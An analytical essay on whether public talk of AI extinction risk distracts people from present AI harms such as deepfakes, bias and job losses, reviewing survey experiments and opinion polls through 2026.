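People who had taken one step tended to say they would take more, but then did about as much as everyone else. If half of a group would normally take a second step, an effect of −0.03 would reduce that to about 49%. In the later analysis, the 95% interval for actual behaviour runs from −0.13 to +0.16, so a strong general tendency to stop after one step is very unlikely. A weak one is still possible. An effect of −0.13 would reduce the share from 50% to about 45%.

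These averages may hide stronger effects in particular people or situations. Geiger and colleagues point out that an intervention can cause both positive and negative spillover, which may cancel out. Also, many people recycle out of habit or to save money. If someone's first step wasn't prompted by worry, it had none to relieve, so her later behaviour isn't evidence for or against single-action bias. Households that have just had a flood and are deciding what to do about the next one would be more suitable subjects.

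### Measuring the relief

Most of this research is evidence about negative spillover. Evidence for single-action bias would have to include a fall in worry between the first step and the second. Werfel asked about moral feelings, and the nudge experiments measured how costly and effective people considered each policy. Hansen and colleagues did ask farmers about worry, but the farmers took no action during the exercise. The idea that a first step discourages others by reducing worry is therefore still largely untested, and the more general claim that one step usually discourages others looks wrong, at least for environmental behaviour.

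A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could recruit people who worry about criminals cloning a relative's voice to ask for money. A randomly chosen half would agree on a secret code word with their family, while the other half would spend the same time on an unrelated task. The researchers would tell everyone how much risk remains with a code word, so that those who chose one would not overestimate its protection. They would measure worry before and after, then offer everyone a second precaution, such as a daily limit on bank transfers.

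Single-action bias predicts that agreeing on a code word will lower people's worry and make them less likely to accept the limit. A third group could agree on a code word and then hear a recording of a cloned voice to revive their fear. If relief ends the search, these people should accept the limit more often than those who only agreed on a code word. They would need to hear the same facts about the remaining danger as the other groups, because otherwise the recording might change their estimate of the danger as well as their fear.

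The groups would have to be large, because the meta-analyses suggest any effect is small. Researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. If worry fell but people accepted the limit just as often, relief would not be enough to end the search for other responses. If they accepted it less often although their worry had not fallen, the researchers would have found negative spillover caused by something other than relief.

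## Does talk of AI catastrophe reduce concern about present AI harms?

The distraction claim is that talk of catastrophic AI risk draws concern or action away from present harms. Some of the people who make it are thinking of governments, and others of the public. As a claim about individuals, it amounts to this argument:

1. Talk of catastrophe makes people more concerned about catastrophe.
2. People can be concerned about only so much.
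3. Therefore, talk of catastrophe makes people less concerned about present harms.

A finite pool of worry doesn't by itself imply that fear of AI catastrophe reduces concern about present AI harms. Someone who starts to fear extinction could worry less about her mortgage or a war abroad instead. If the pool is a ceiling on total worry, she needn't worry less about anything unless she is near it. Concern about other AI harms may be what falls, but that needs its own evidence.

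### The case that extinction is a distraction

In June 2023, soon after hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, Nature's editors urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI was already doing harm. They compared the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand" that draws attention away from the real issues. They argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies attract investment and resist regulation.

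Alex Hanna, a research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023). The harms they list include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. They accused AI companies of misdirecting regulators towards "imaginary scenarios", and urged regulators and the public not to be misled. Bender still held this view in May 2026, when she told the BBC that companies want people to "look over here" and ignore environmental damage and exploited workers (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

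Ball, writing in September 2026, is more charitable about motives. He thinks Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic employee, was sincere, and so was Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic engineer who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at 10% or more. He objects instead that such claims get more clicks than accounts of AI as a useful tool, and that journalists don't question them properly. Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, told him that the two men's posts got huge coverage because such claims always do.

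Most of this is about attention rather than worry, and so is the complaint by the bioethicist Nancy Jecker and her colleagues. According to the University of Washington's summary, they think predictions of distant disaster take the public's focus away from today's problems and from AI's benefits.

### Why not care about both?

The philosopher Huw Price has replied to Nature's editors twice, in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) and *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). In the second reply, he asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. Regulators will have to deal with both, and decisions about today's systems may limit what they can do about later ones. He accepts that time and money are finite, but thinks this is a reason for people working on the two kinds of risk to collaborate. Price gives no evidence that people can care about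 both, and the critics he answers give little evidence to the contrary.

His main argument is that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. For comparison, he assumes that commercial aviation has about three serious accidents a year among some 100,000 flights a day, or roughly one for every 10 million flights. He treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that threatens the whole species. Even a one-in-10-million chance of killing 8 billion people would mean 800 expected deaths.

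One objection is that this principle would let anyone demand attention by inventing a large enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities people have given for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny.

Price's principle doesn't settle whether attention to AI catastrophe reduces concern about present harms. If that attention does lower concern about deepfakes, Price could accept the loss as worthwhile. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is negligible would object to even a small loss. Experiments can measure how much concern falls, but they can't settle that disagreement.

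### Do warnings of extinction raise concern about it?

If warnings of extinction leave people unmoved, they can't displace other worries by creating a new one. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, suspect that such warnings do leave people largely unmoved. The researchers want the public to demand action on AI, including on catastrophic risk, but think talking about extinction is a poor way to achieve that.

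About 60% of people in the cited polls said they were concerned about losing control of AI, and that share held steady despite years of prominent warnings. Search volume for "AI extinction" also stayed very low. When Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that reminders of death make people defensive, that people underestimate exponential growth, and that they struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. These explanations come from general psychology, and the message tests don't show which of them is right. The tests were also about what might mobilise people, and a message can frighten people without moving them to act. The polls are more relevant, because if concern about losing control of AI has not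 grown, it can hardly have crowded out concern about bias. But Trippenbach and colleagues were writing in November 2025, before the warnings of September 2026, which may have had more effect because they came from inside the companies.

### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim directly on individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, none of whom could take part twice. Study 1, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Study 3, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans.

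In each study, Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to one of four groups. One group saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second saw five about AI's immediate harms, and a third saw five about its benefits. The control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the style would be the same across groups.

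Participants then answered up to three types of question about existential risks, immediate harms and benefits:

- **Capability:** how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the outcome.
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome was within the next ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant its effects would be if it happened.

Study 1 used only the first of these. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that it might not separate how likely a harm is from how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked about likelihood and impact separately. In Study 3 they used all three, partly to check the earlier results.

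They preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, including the distraction hypothesis in each. They reported two P values for each result, an ordinary one and a higher one adjusted for the number of tests. (A result is significant at the usual level if its P value is below 0.05.)

The table shows how the group that read about existential risk differed from the control group. A P value listed as 0.00 is less than 0.005.

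| Rating | Study | Scale | Difference | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
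| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. This supports the first step of the argument, though people answered within minutes of reading, so any lasting effect is untested. The evidence is weaker on the ten-point scale, where the rise is not significant after adjustment.

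If the distraction claim were right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen, but six of the seven differences are increases. Of these, only the increase in perceived capability in Study 1 is significant after adjustment, and it suggests that concern about catastrophe spreads to present harms.

Another possible explanation for that rise is that people who read headlines about AI ending humanity infer that AI is powerful, so it can do more everyday damage too. They could raise their ratings of what AI is capable of without becoming more worried about it.

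### The fall in Study 2

The exception is in Study 2, where the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points, as the distraction claim predicts. The adjusted P value of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but that is a poor reason to dismiss the result, since a P value of 0.049 would be hardly any stronger evidence. A better reason is that responses to the same question in Study 3 rose by 0.11 points, a change that chance could easily explain.

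Even so, the two estimates are surprisingly far apart, with a gap of 0.53 points. Based on the P values, the standard error (how much an estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the study) was about 0.15 in Study 3 and no more than that in Study 2. If the true effect were the same in both studies, chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. This calculation overstates the conflict somewhat, because the fall in Study 2 was the most extreme of many results, and extreme results tend to shrink when researchers repeat a study.

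The studies also differed in ways that might matter. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, while all those in Study 3 were American. Participants in Study 2 each rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 rated every statement.

The number of statements could have changed how people used the scale. Suppose a woman uses 10 for the worst outcome she has in mind. Before reading about extinction, she would have given biased hiring a 7. Now she gives it a 6 because 10 means human extinction, even though she cares about biased hiring as much as before. In Study 3, the control group also rated every statement about existential risk, so more of its members would have been thinking about extinction, which could have eliminated the difference between the groups.

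This would also explain why the perceived likelihood of immediate harms didn't fall along with their impact in Study 2, since extinction gives people no reason to change what they mean by "likely". It is a guess, but other researchers could check it, because Hoes and Gilardi randomised the order of the statements in Study 3 and published their data. If the guess is right, the fall in perceived impact should reappear among people who rated immediate harms before the statements about existential risk.

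Participants in Study 3 thought existential risks were less likely than immediate harms but rated the impact of the two about equally. This is another oddity in the impact ratings, because few people can really believe that permanently losing control of AI would matter no more than misinformation. A scale that stops at 10 may not leave enough room to show the difference, or people may have been answering a vaguer question about how much each subject matters. Impact ratings are therefore weak evidence in either direction.

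### How much distraction is still possible

Hoes and Gilardi's article doesn't state a confidence interval for the rise of 0.11 in Study 3, but the P value implies an approximate one. A P value of 0.45 means that the estimate is about 0.755 standard errors from zero, so

standard error ≈ 0.11 / 0.755 ≈ 0.146

95% interval ≈ 0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.146, or −0.18 to +0.40

Study 3 is therefore hard to reconcile with an average fall of more than about 0.18 points on the ten-point scale. A fall of 0.18 would result if 18 in every 100 people lowered their rating by one point and the rest kept theirs the same. The same calculation gives an interval of −0.18 to +0.32 for the likelihood of immediate harms, and −0.11 to +0.39 for AI's capability to cause them.

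This leaves out the conflicting result from Study 2. If the two studies are given equal weight, the average change in perceived impact is roughly −0.15 points, with an interval from about −0.36 to +0.05. Averaging is questionable when two studies disagree this much, but ignoring one of them is worse. On the averaged estimate, a fall of a third of a point is still possible, but a fall of a whole point is very unlikely.

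The finite pool of worry could still exist even though these experiments rule out a large distraction. The headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.31 points on the ten-point scale. Suppose they raised worry about catastrophe by the same amount. If a person's total worry is constant, her other worries must then fall by a total of 0.31 points. Spread evenly over ten other worries, that is about 0.03 points each, far too little for these experiments to detect. Even if the whole drop were split evenly among three present AI harms, worry about each would fall by only about 0.10 points, which is well within the intervals.

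This gives little support to the distraction claim. If warnings barely raise fear of catastrophe, they can't displace much worry about other things, even if people's capacity for worry is limited. A finite pool of worry would seriously reduce concern about deepfakes only if people became much more afraid of extinction than these participants did.

Hoes draws a fairly modest conclusion in the University of Zurich's press release about the research, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. She describes discussion of long-term risks as "not automatically occurring at the expense" of alertness to present problems. That fits the evidence better than the research article's title, which rules out distraction altogether.

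### Perceived risk, worry and attention

None of the questions about capability, likelihood and impact measured worry. In the press release, Gilardi describes respondents as "much more worried" about present risks than about future catastrophes, but their answers were closer to perceived risk, which is only loosely related to worry. Someone who considers extinction improbable might still be frightened by it, and might then worry less about job losses while still rating them as very likely.

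The experiments also couldn't show whether people had stopped thinking about immediate harms, as Nature's editors feared they would, because asking participants to rate a harm made them think about it. Someone who hasn't thought about deepfakes for months, because every AI story he reads is about extinction, may still rate them 8 out of 10 when a researcher asks about them.

A third possibility is that talk of catastrophe changes which harms people prioritize. Participants in Studies 1 and 2 also ranked outcomes, but the published results are ratings. The rankings might show more sign of distraction than the ratings do, because moving one harm up a ranking moves another down. Hoes and Gilardi write that immediate harms remained "top priorities" for people who had read about existential threats, but high ratings alone don't establish that.

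The early studies included some questions closer to action. Participants could support or sign a petition for responsible AI development, and those in Study 2 also reported whether they favoured policies to govern AI. Even these questions might not separate the two kinds of concern, because someone may sign such a petition out of fear of extinction or out of anger about biased software. Offering two petitions, one about extinction and one about biased software, would be more informative, especially if people could sign only one.

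### Five headlines and years of news

Each participant saw five headlines once and answered questions soon afterwards. Over years of news, small effects could add up or people could stop reacting, and a single session can't show which would happen.

The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples for ideology and gender, but that doesn't make them representative in other respects. People who answer surveys online may already know a good deal about AI and have firm opinions, which headlines are less likely to change. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair, but the effect might be a different size among people who have never used a chatbot.

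Rewriting the headlines in one style removed differences that could have skewed the results, but it may also have made them less frightening than real warnings. In early 2024, many participants could dismiss extinction as science fiction. By September 2026, readers were hearing an engineer at a leading AI company put the odds at 10% or more. If people find such warnings more believable, their fear of catastrophe could rise much more than it did after reading the headlines. That would be a harder test of whether their other concerns hold up.

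The choice of control group may also have hidden some displacement. The control group read nothing, so the group that read about extinction differed from it both in reading about catastrophe and in spending several minutes reading about AI. If thinking about AI at all makes its harms seem larger, that could have offset a fall in concern about present harms caused by the talk of catastrophe. Adding a group that reads neutral articles about how companies build AI systems would separate the two effects.

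Study 3 repeated parts of Studies 1 and 2, but the same researchers ran it, only weeks after Study 2. Later work still relies heavily on these experiments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, published more than two years after the last experiment, cites them as evidence against the idea that talk of AI catastrophe simply distracts individuals from present harms. A replication by another team that used warnings from 2026 and asked directly about worry would be more useful than another analysis of the 2024 ratings.

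### Stories that take another story's place

The distraction claim can be true even if worry has no limit. Suppose a newspaper has room for one AI story a day, and that a story about deepfakes raises readers' concern about deepfakes by 0.2 points while a story about extinction leaves it unchanged. Each time the editor runs the extinction story instead, readers' concern about deepfakes doesn't fall, but it is 0.2 points lower than it would have been.

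Hoes and Gilardi's main comparison can't detect whether people lose concern about present harms because stories about catastrophe replace stories about those harms, which is what many critics complain about. The control group read no headlines, so the people who read about extinction didn't miss any stories about bias or deepfakes that the control group saw. The experiments show the effect of adding talk of catastrophe to what people already read.

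*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis that also considers effects on policy, finds the distraction argument largely unsupported, partly because attention to immediate harms has not fallen and in some cases has grown alongside discussion of existential risk. This reasoning has the same gap, because if interest in AI is growing quickly, attention to deepfakes can rise every year and still be lower than it would have been without talk of extinction.

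Comparing people who read about extinction with people who read about immediate harms is a better test of this version of the claim. If the second group became more concerned about immediate harms than the first, the difference is how much of that concern a reader loses when a story about extinction replaces one about immediate harms.

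## Do deepfakes, job losses and bias reduce or raise concern about AI catastrophe?

Deepfakes could make people less concerned about extinction even if warnings of extinction don't change their concern about deepfakes. Such effects can work in only one direction. In the experiments on climate policy, people who decided on a green energy nudge first were less likely to support a carbon tax, but deciding on the tax first did not make people less likely to support the nudge.

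Concern about AI catastrophe may be easier to displace than concern about deepfakes, job losses and bias. Fewer people feel it strongly, and nothing in daily life reminds them of it. Evensen and colleagues suggested that worry about the climate persisted through the pandemic because it had become so familiar. Few people have feared an AI takeover for as long as many have worried about the climate.

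Present harms may also affect concern about catastrophe by changing how capable people think AI is. Someone who hears that software now does the work of a whole accounts department may find it easier to believe that AI could escape human control, and a convincing deepfake might have the same effect. But hiring software that rejects good candidates because of their surnames may make AI seem too incompetent to outwit people. News about bias could therefore reduce fear of catastrophe even if people's capacity for worry is unlimited.

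### The other half of the headline experiments

Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments that could test whether news of AI's immediate harms displaces concern about catastrophe. In each, one group read five headlines about those harms and a control group read nothing. If the news displaces that concern, the group that read the headlines should have rated existential risks lower than the control group did.

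Their article doesn't give an estimate of that difference. It charts each group's average ratings in Study 3, but its analysis covers the opposite question, whether headlines about existential risk distract people from immediate harms. The data are public, so other researchers could calculate the estimate fairly easily.

Comparing the immediate-harm group with the control group would give a moderately precise answer. Study 3 divided 4,800 people among four groups, about 1,200 in each. Judging by its P value, the effect of the existential-risk headlines on the ten-point capability scale had a standard error of about 0.15, and the immediate-harm comparison should have a similar one. The study would therefore have had an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 0.42 points (2.8 × 0.15), before any correction for the number of tests. It could easily have missed a fall of a quarter of a point.

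Hoes and Gilardi also ran a factor analysis, which groups questions by how closely their answers vary together. Questions about existential risks and immediate risks fell into separate groups. People's ratings therefore reflect more than a single attitude to AI, and their concern about one kind of risk could change without their concern about the other changing.

They also measured how important people considered other societal issues. This could show whether news about AI harms reduces concern about subjects other than AI, as a finite pool of worry would predict if concern about other AI harms doesn't fall. The article doesn't report that result either.

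### Deepfakes and extinction in YouGov's polls

Most other evidence comes from opinion polls, few of which repeat the same question for long. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* says that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare, and that the polling company YouGov is one of the few sources.

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI could cause the end of the human race. YouGov (2025) found that this concern rose between March and June 2025, and also found strong concern about deepfakes and several other harms. YouGov (2026) repeated the questions the following spring.

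| Concern | March 2025 | June 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ending the human race (very or somewhat concerned) | 37% | 43% | 45% |
| Misleading deepfakes (very concerned) | 58% | 63% | 63% |
| Dependence on technology (very concerned) | 45% | 50% | 49% |
| Less human creativity and drive (very concerned) | 44% | 49% | 50% |
| Less face-to-face contact (very concerned) | 41% | 46% | 47% |

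The figure in the first row rose by eight points in about a year. It should have fallen if rising concern about deepfakes had displaced much concern about extinction.

The changes in spring 2025 call for some caution because they are small. The June poll had a margin of error of about four points. If the March poll was about as large, chance alone would produce a difference of at least six points about 4% of the time, and at least five points about 8% of the time. The 2025 article also names only the harms for which strong concern had increased. But the April 2026 results are all within two points of those from June 2025, so the earlier rise was probably real.

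Over a longer period, the rise in concern after March 2025 looks more like a recovery. In April 2023, 46% of the 20,810 adults in a poll by YouGov (2023) were concerned about AI ending the human race. In a smaller YouGov (2023) poll that November, 43% were. Concern had fallen by March 2025, then returned to about its April 2023 level by April 2026.

The share of workers concerned that AI would cost them their job or cut their hours hardly changed in that time. It was 35% in July 2023, 36% in April 2026, and within a point of 35% in the polls between, so this worry can't explain why concern about AI catastrophe fell and then recovered.

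Expectations about jobs changed much more. The share of workers who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, then rose to 41% by April 2026. Concern about extinction did not fall as expectations of job losses rose again, which counts against the idea that the earlier drop had left people more able to worry about extinction.

Polls offer less evidence about bias. In April 2026, 37% of Americans were very concerned about AI reinforcing societal biases, the lowest share for any of the 15 harms on YouGov's list. Another 19% were unsure, the highest share on the list. Bias probably troubles too few people to displace much of the public's concern about extinction, though it could do so among those who care most about bias.

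### Growing fears about jobs

Other pollsters found that Americans had become much more pessimistic about jobs by 2026. The table combines results from Quinnipiac University (2026), Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), and McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), which is based on Pew Research Center surveys.

| Pollster | Opinion | Earlier | Later |
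|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | AI will reduce job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University | Concerned that AI may make own job obsolete (workers only) | 21% (April 2025) | 30% (March 2026) |
| McClain and Park | AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% (2024) | 71% (2026) |
| Gallup | AI will reduce jobs over ten years | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) |

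Only the second row measures something like worry. Its nine-point rise conflicts with YouGov's flat results, perhaps because the questions were worded differently. Quinnipiac asked whether AI might make a person's job obsolete, while YouGov asked about losing a job or having hours or pay cut.

Between spring 2025 and spring 2026, the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose by 14 points in Quinnipiac's polls. Over almost the same period, concern about extinction rose by eight points in YouGov's. These trends are the closest the polls come to a test of whether a present harm displaces concern about catastrophe. Fear of unemployment didn't cause a net fall in fear of extinction, although fear of extinction might have risen more without it.

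Fears about jobs also don't automatically make people more negative about AI in general. Among adults under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% between 2024 and 2026, and the share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% to 55%. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share expecting fewer jobs rose slightly, from 69% to 72%, but the share more concerned than excited fell from 56% to 47%. If worry about jobs spreads to other AI harms, it doesn't spread equally in every age group.

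### Why concerns can rise together

Fears of unemployment and extinction from AI may rise together because they have a common cause, even if neither affects the other. For example, people might become more afraid of both after reading more about AI, using more impressive systems, or losing trust in AI companies.

General opinion of AI could plausibly drive both kinds of concern. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Concern about extinction followed a similar path in YouGov's polls. People may have come to like AI more and then less, and answered both questions accordingly. But in Pew's surveys, the share more concerned than excited about AI stayed between 50% and 52% from 2023 to 2026.

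Trippenbach and colleagues suggest a broader cause. They draw on a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which women and people on lower incomes were more concerned than others about AI's negative effects. They argue that people who already feel the system works against them see AI as part of that system. Someone who feels this way could expect AI companies to take her job and to be reckless with her life.

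The survey also identified a group of fairly affluent people the researchers call "World Guardians". Its members worry about job losses, deepfakes, AI in warfare and the climate, although they feel their own jobs are fairly safe. The group shows that people can have many such worries at once. But the researchers picked it out partly because of its high concern about AI, so it isn't evidence of how most people worry.

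A common cause can also hide the displacement of one concern by another. Suppose a year of heavy AI news would by itself raise concern about both job losses and extinction by ten points, but the growing concern about jobs lowers concern about extinction by two. Polls would show concern about jobs up ten points and concern about extinction up eight, so the two would seem to rise together and the partial displacement would go unnoticed.

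YouGov could separate these effects simply by changing the order of its questions. In April 2026, respondents rated their concern about ten other harms before answering the question about extinction. If a random half had answered the extinction question first, any difference between the halves beyond chance would show how thinking about present harms affects concern about extinction. With 1,099 people, that poll could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more. A poll as large as the one in April 2023 could detect a difference of about two and a half points.

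### The warnings of September 2026

The warnings from AI executives in September 2026 were a kind of natural experiment, an event that researchers don't control but that changes something at a known time. The warnings made catastrophe more prominent, but not present-day harms. This makes them a better test of whether talk of catastrophe affects other concerns than of whether deepfakes or lost jobs affect fear of catastrophe.

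Many Americans were concerned after the warnings. On 16 September, the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk, and Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Two days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned.

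None of these figures shows a rise by itself. Quinnipiac's 73% and the 45% that YouGov found in April can't be compared directly, because the polls asked different questions. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten human survival", which is easier to agree with than the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race", which YouGov asked about. YouGov also let people say they were unsure, and 18% did, while 2% gave Quinnipiac no opinion. Leaving out both groups raises YouGov's figure to 54% and Quinnipiac's to about 74%, which alone reduces the gap from 28 points to about 20.

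In another YouGov survey, 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. That is slightly lower than the share concerned about AI doing so, even though AI is a technology. The difference is small enough to be chance, but naming AI may also raise concern by bringing a particular disaster to mind.

The warnings probably increased concern. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll from 18 to 21 September. But general concern about AI could rise because people become more afraid of extinction, unemployment or both.

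Quinnipiac asked Americans both before and after the warnings whether AI would do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. In March, 55% expected more harm, and in September, 53% did. The share expecting more good was 34% both times. If the warnings made people more afraid for human survival, that fear did not noticeably raise or lower the harm they expected in daily life. The comparison is rough because the polls were six months apart and the question covers every effect AI might have on daily life.

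To test how present harms affect fear of catastrophe, researchers would need a harm that occurs suddenly, such as a faked video that decides an election. If they were already surveying people about extinction every week, they could see whether concern fell while the video was widely discussed. A country where few people saw it would make a useful comparison.

### Liberals and conservatives

Since 2023, concern about AI causing human extinction has risen among liberals but barely changed among conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives.

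National averages can hide a split like this. Liberals made up about 27% of the sample in a CBS News (2026) poll that May. If their share of the population is similar, a 19-point rise among liberals adds only about five points to the national figure. Someone who saw only that figure might conclude that Americans in general had become a little more worried.

A finite pool of worry can't easily explain the split. Liberals would have had to lose other worries since 2023 to make room for this one, but they had probably gained some, with a Republican president in office since January 2025.

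The CBS poll suggests a better explanation, which is distrust of the government and AI companies. About 85% of liberals thought that government policy would not ensure that people use AI appropriately, compared with 51% of conservatives. Liberals were also more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (78% against 56%) and to think that AI companies were trying to gain more power (86% against 75%). A person who believes that nobody will restrain these companies has reason to fear both unemployment and a loss of human control. This is a case of the shared culprit, in which blaming a source for one harm leads people to expect others from it. But the poll had no question about extinction, so the results can't show whether the people who distrusted the government were the ones who feared AI most.

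In data from October 2025, however, the research site Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on Americans' overall concern about AI, though conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. Its statistical model, which also included other personal characteristics, explained only 8% of the variation in concern. The longer report by Travis M. covers 16 concerns about AI, so a split over extinction could be missing from the overall measure if most of the other concerns were less political.

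The split may also have widened since then. In YouGov's poll of 18 to 21 September 2026, 53% of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a survey from that summer in which overall confidence barely changed because the two parties' levels of confidence had swapped. Majorities of both parties still wanted strict regulation (62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans).

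### Opposition to data centres

In 2026, many Americans turned against AI data centres. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows this change better than most polls because Annenberg interviewed 1,241 of its respondents twice, in February or March and again in June or July.

Among these people, opposition to new data centres in their area rose by 12.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.0 to 16.1). The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years fell by 1.4 points, but the interval runs from a fall of 5.1 to a rise of 2.3, so overall pessimism may not have changed at all.

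This doesn't look like either displacement or a broad spread of concern. If opposition to data centres had spread to AI as a whole, many more people should have expected AI to have a negative impact. The increase in people expecting one is less than a fifth of the increase in opposition, even at the top of its interval. If worry about data centres had displaced other worries about AI, overall pessimism might have fallen, but a large fall is also outside the interval.

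People may think of a data centre as a local nuisance. Someone who objects to one because it could raise her electricity bill may blame the developer or the utility company, and she learns nothing about whether AI will take jobs or escape control. Local concerns may also cross party lines more easily. In the full samples, opposition to data centres rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans, whereas the parties split over extinction.

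The survey had no question about extinction, and people can oppose a data centre without worrying about it. Expected overall impact is also a poor measure of whether concern about one AI harm displaces concern about another, because people's answers presumably reflect their views of data centres. Someone could come to think worse of data centres and think less about deepfakes, yet give the same overall answer.

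Many people interviewed changed their views on AI's overall impact, since the correlation between their first and second answers was only 0.64, but the changes largely cancelled out. Researchers could use the same interviews to check whether the people who turned against data centres became more or less pessimistic about AI than those who didn't, which the published averages don't show.

### Which harm people fear more

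Quinnipiac University asked Americans in September whether they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Fifty-two per cent chose people and 33% chose agents.

The answers don't show how much more people worry about one threat than the other. Someone whose worry is 8 out of 10 about misuse and 7 about autonomous agents gives the same answer as someone whose worries are 8 and 1. Many people are probably more like the first person. Since 73% were concerned about AI threatening human survival and only 33% chose autonomous agents, at least 40% of Americans were concerned about survival but didn't choose agents.

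The question also doesn't separate present harms from catastrophe. A respondent who chose human misuse may have been thinking of fraud and deepfakes, or of someone using AI to design a biological weapon, which could cause mass death.

Fear of an AI catastrophe can seem rarer when people are asked to pick the likeliest threats from a list than when they are asked how concerned they are about AI. In a survey of several Western countries in August 2025, YouGov asked people to choose the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Only 9% to 16% included robots or AI. Two months earlier, 43% of Americans had said they were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. Someone with that concern could still leave AI out of their three choices if they thought other causes were more likely.

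In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested which AI harms might move people to act. They showed 1,063 Americans messages about six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each theme had three messages. Participants answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. The results varied more between groups than the paper's abstract suggests. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

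The test doesn't show that concern about jobs and children crowds out concern about extinction, because it didn't measure concern before and after people read the messages. Like Quinnipiac's question, it could only rank the themes, and the ranking would be the same even if each message about jobs also made people more afraid of extinction.

Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which could kill millions of people, did better than messages about inequality or mental health, so present harms did not always do better than catastrophe. None of the six themes was deepfakes or bias, and inequality is only loosely related to bias. A few messages can also change a theme's score a lot. One message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been close to neutral.

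Even job loss, the winning theme, might not lead to much action. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw the threat as a political problem. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

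## Competition among AI harms for political action

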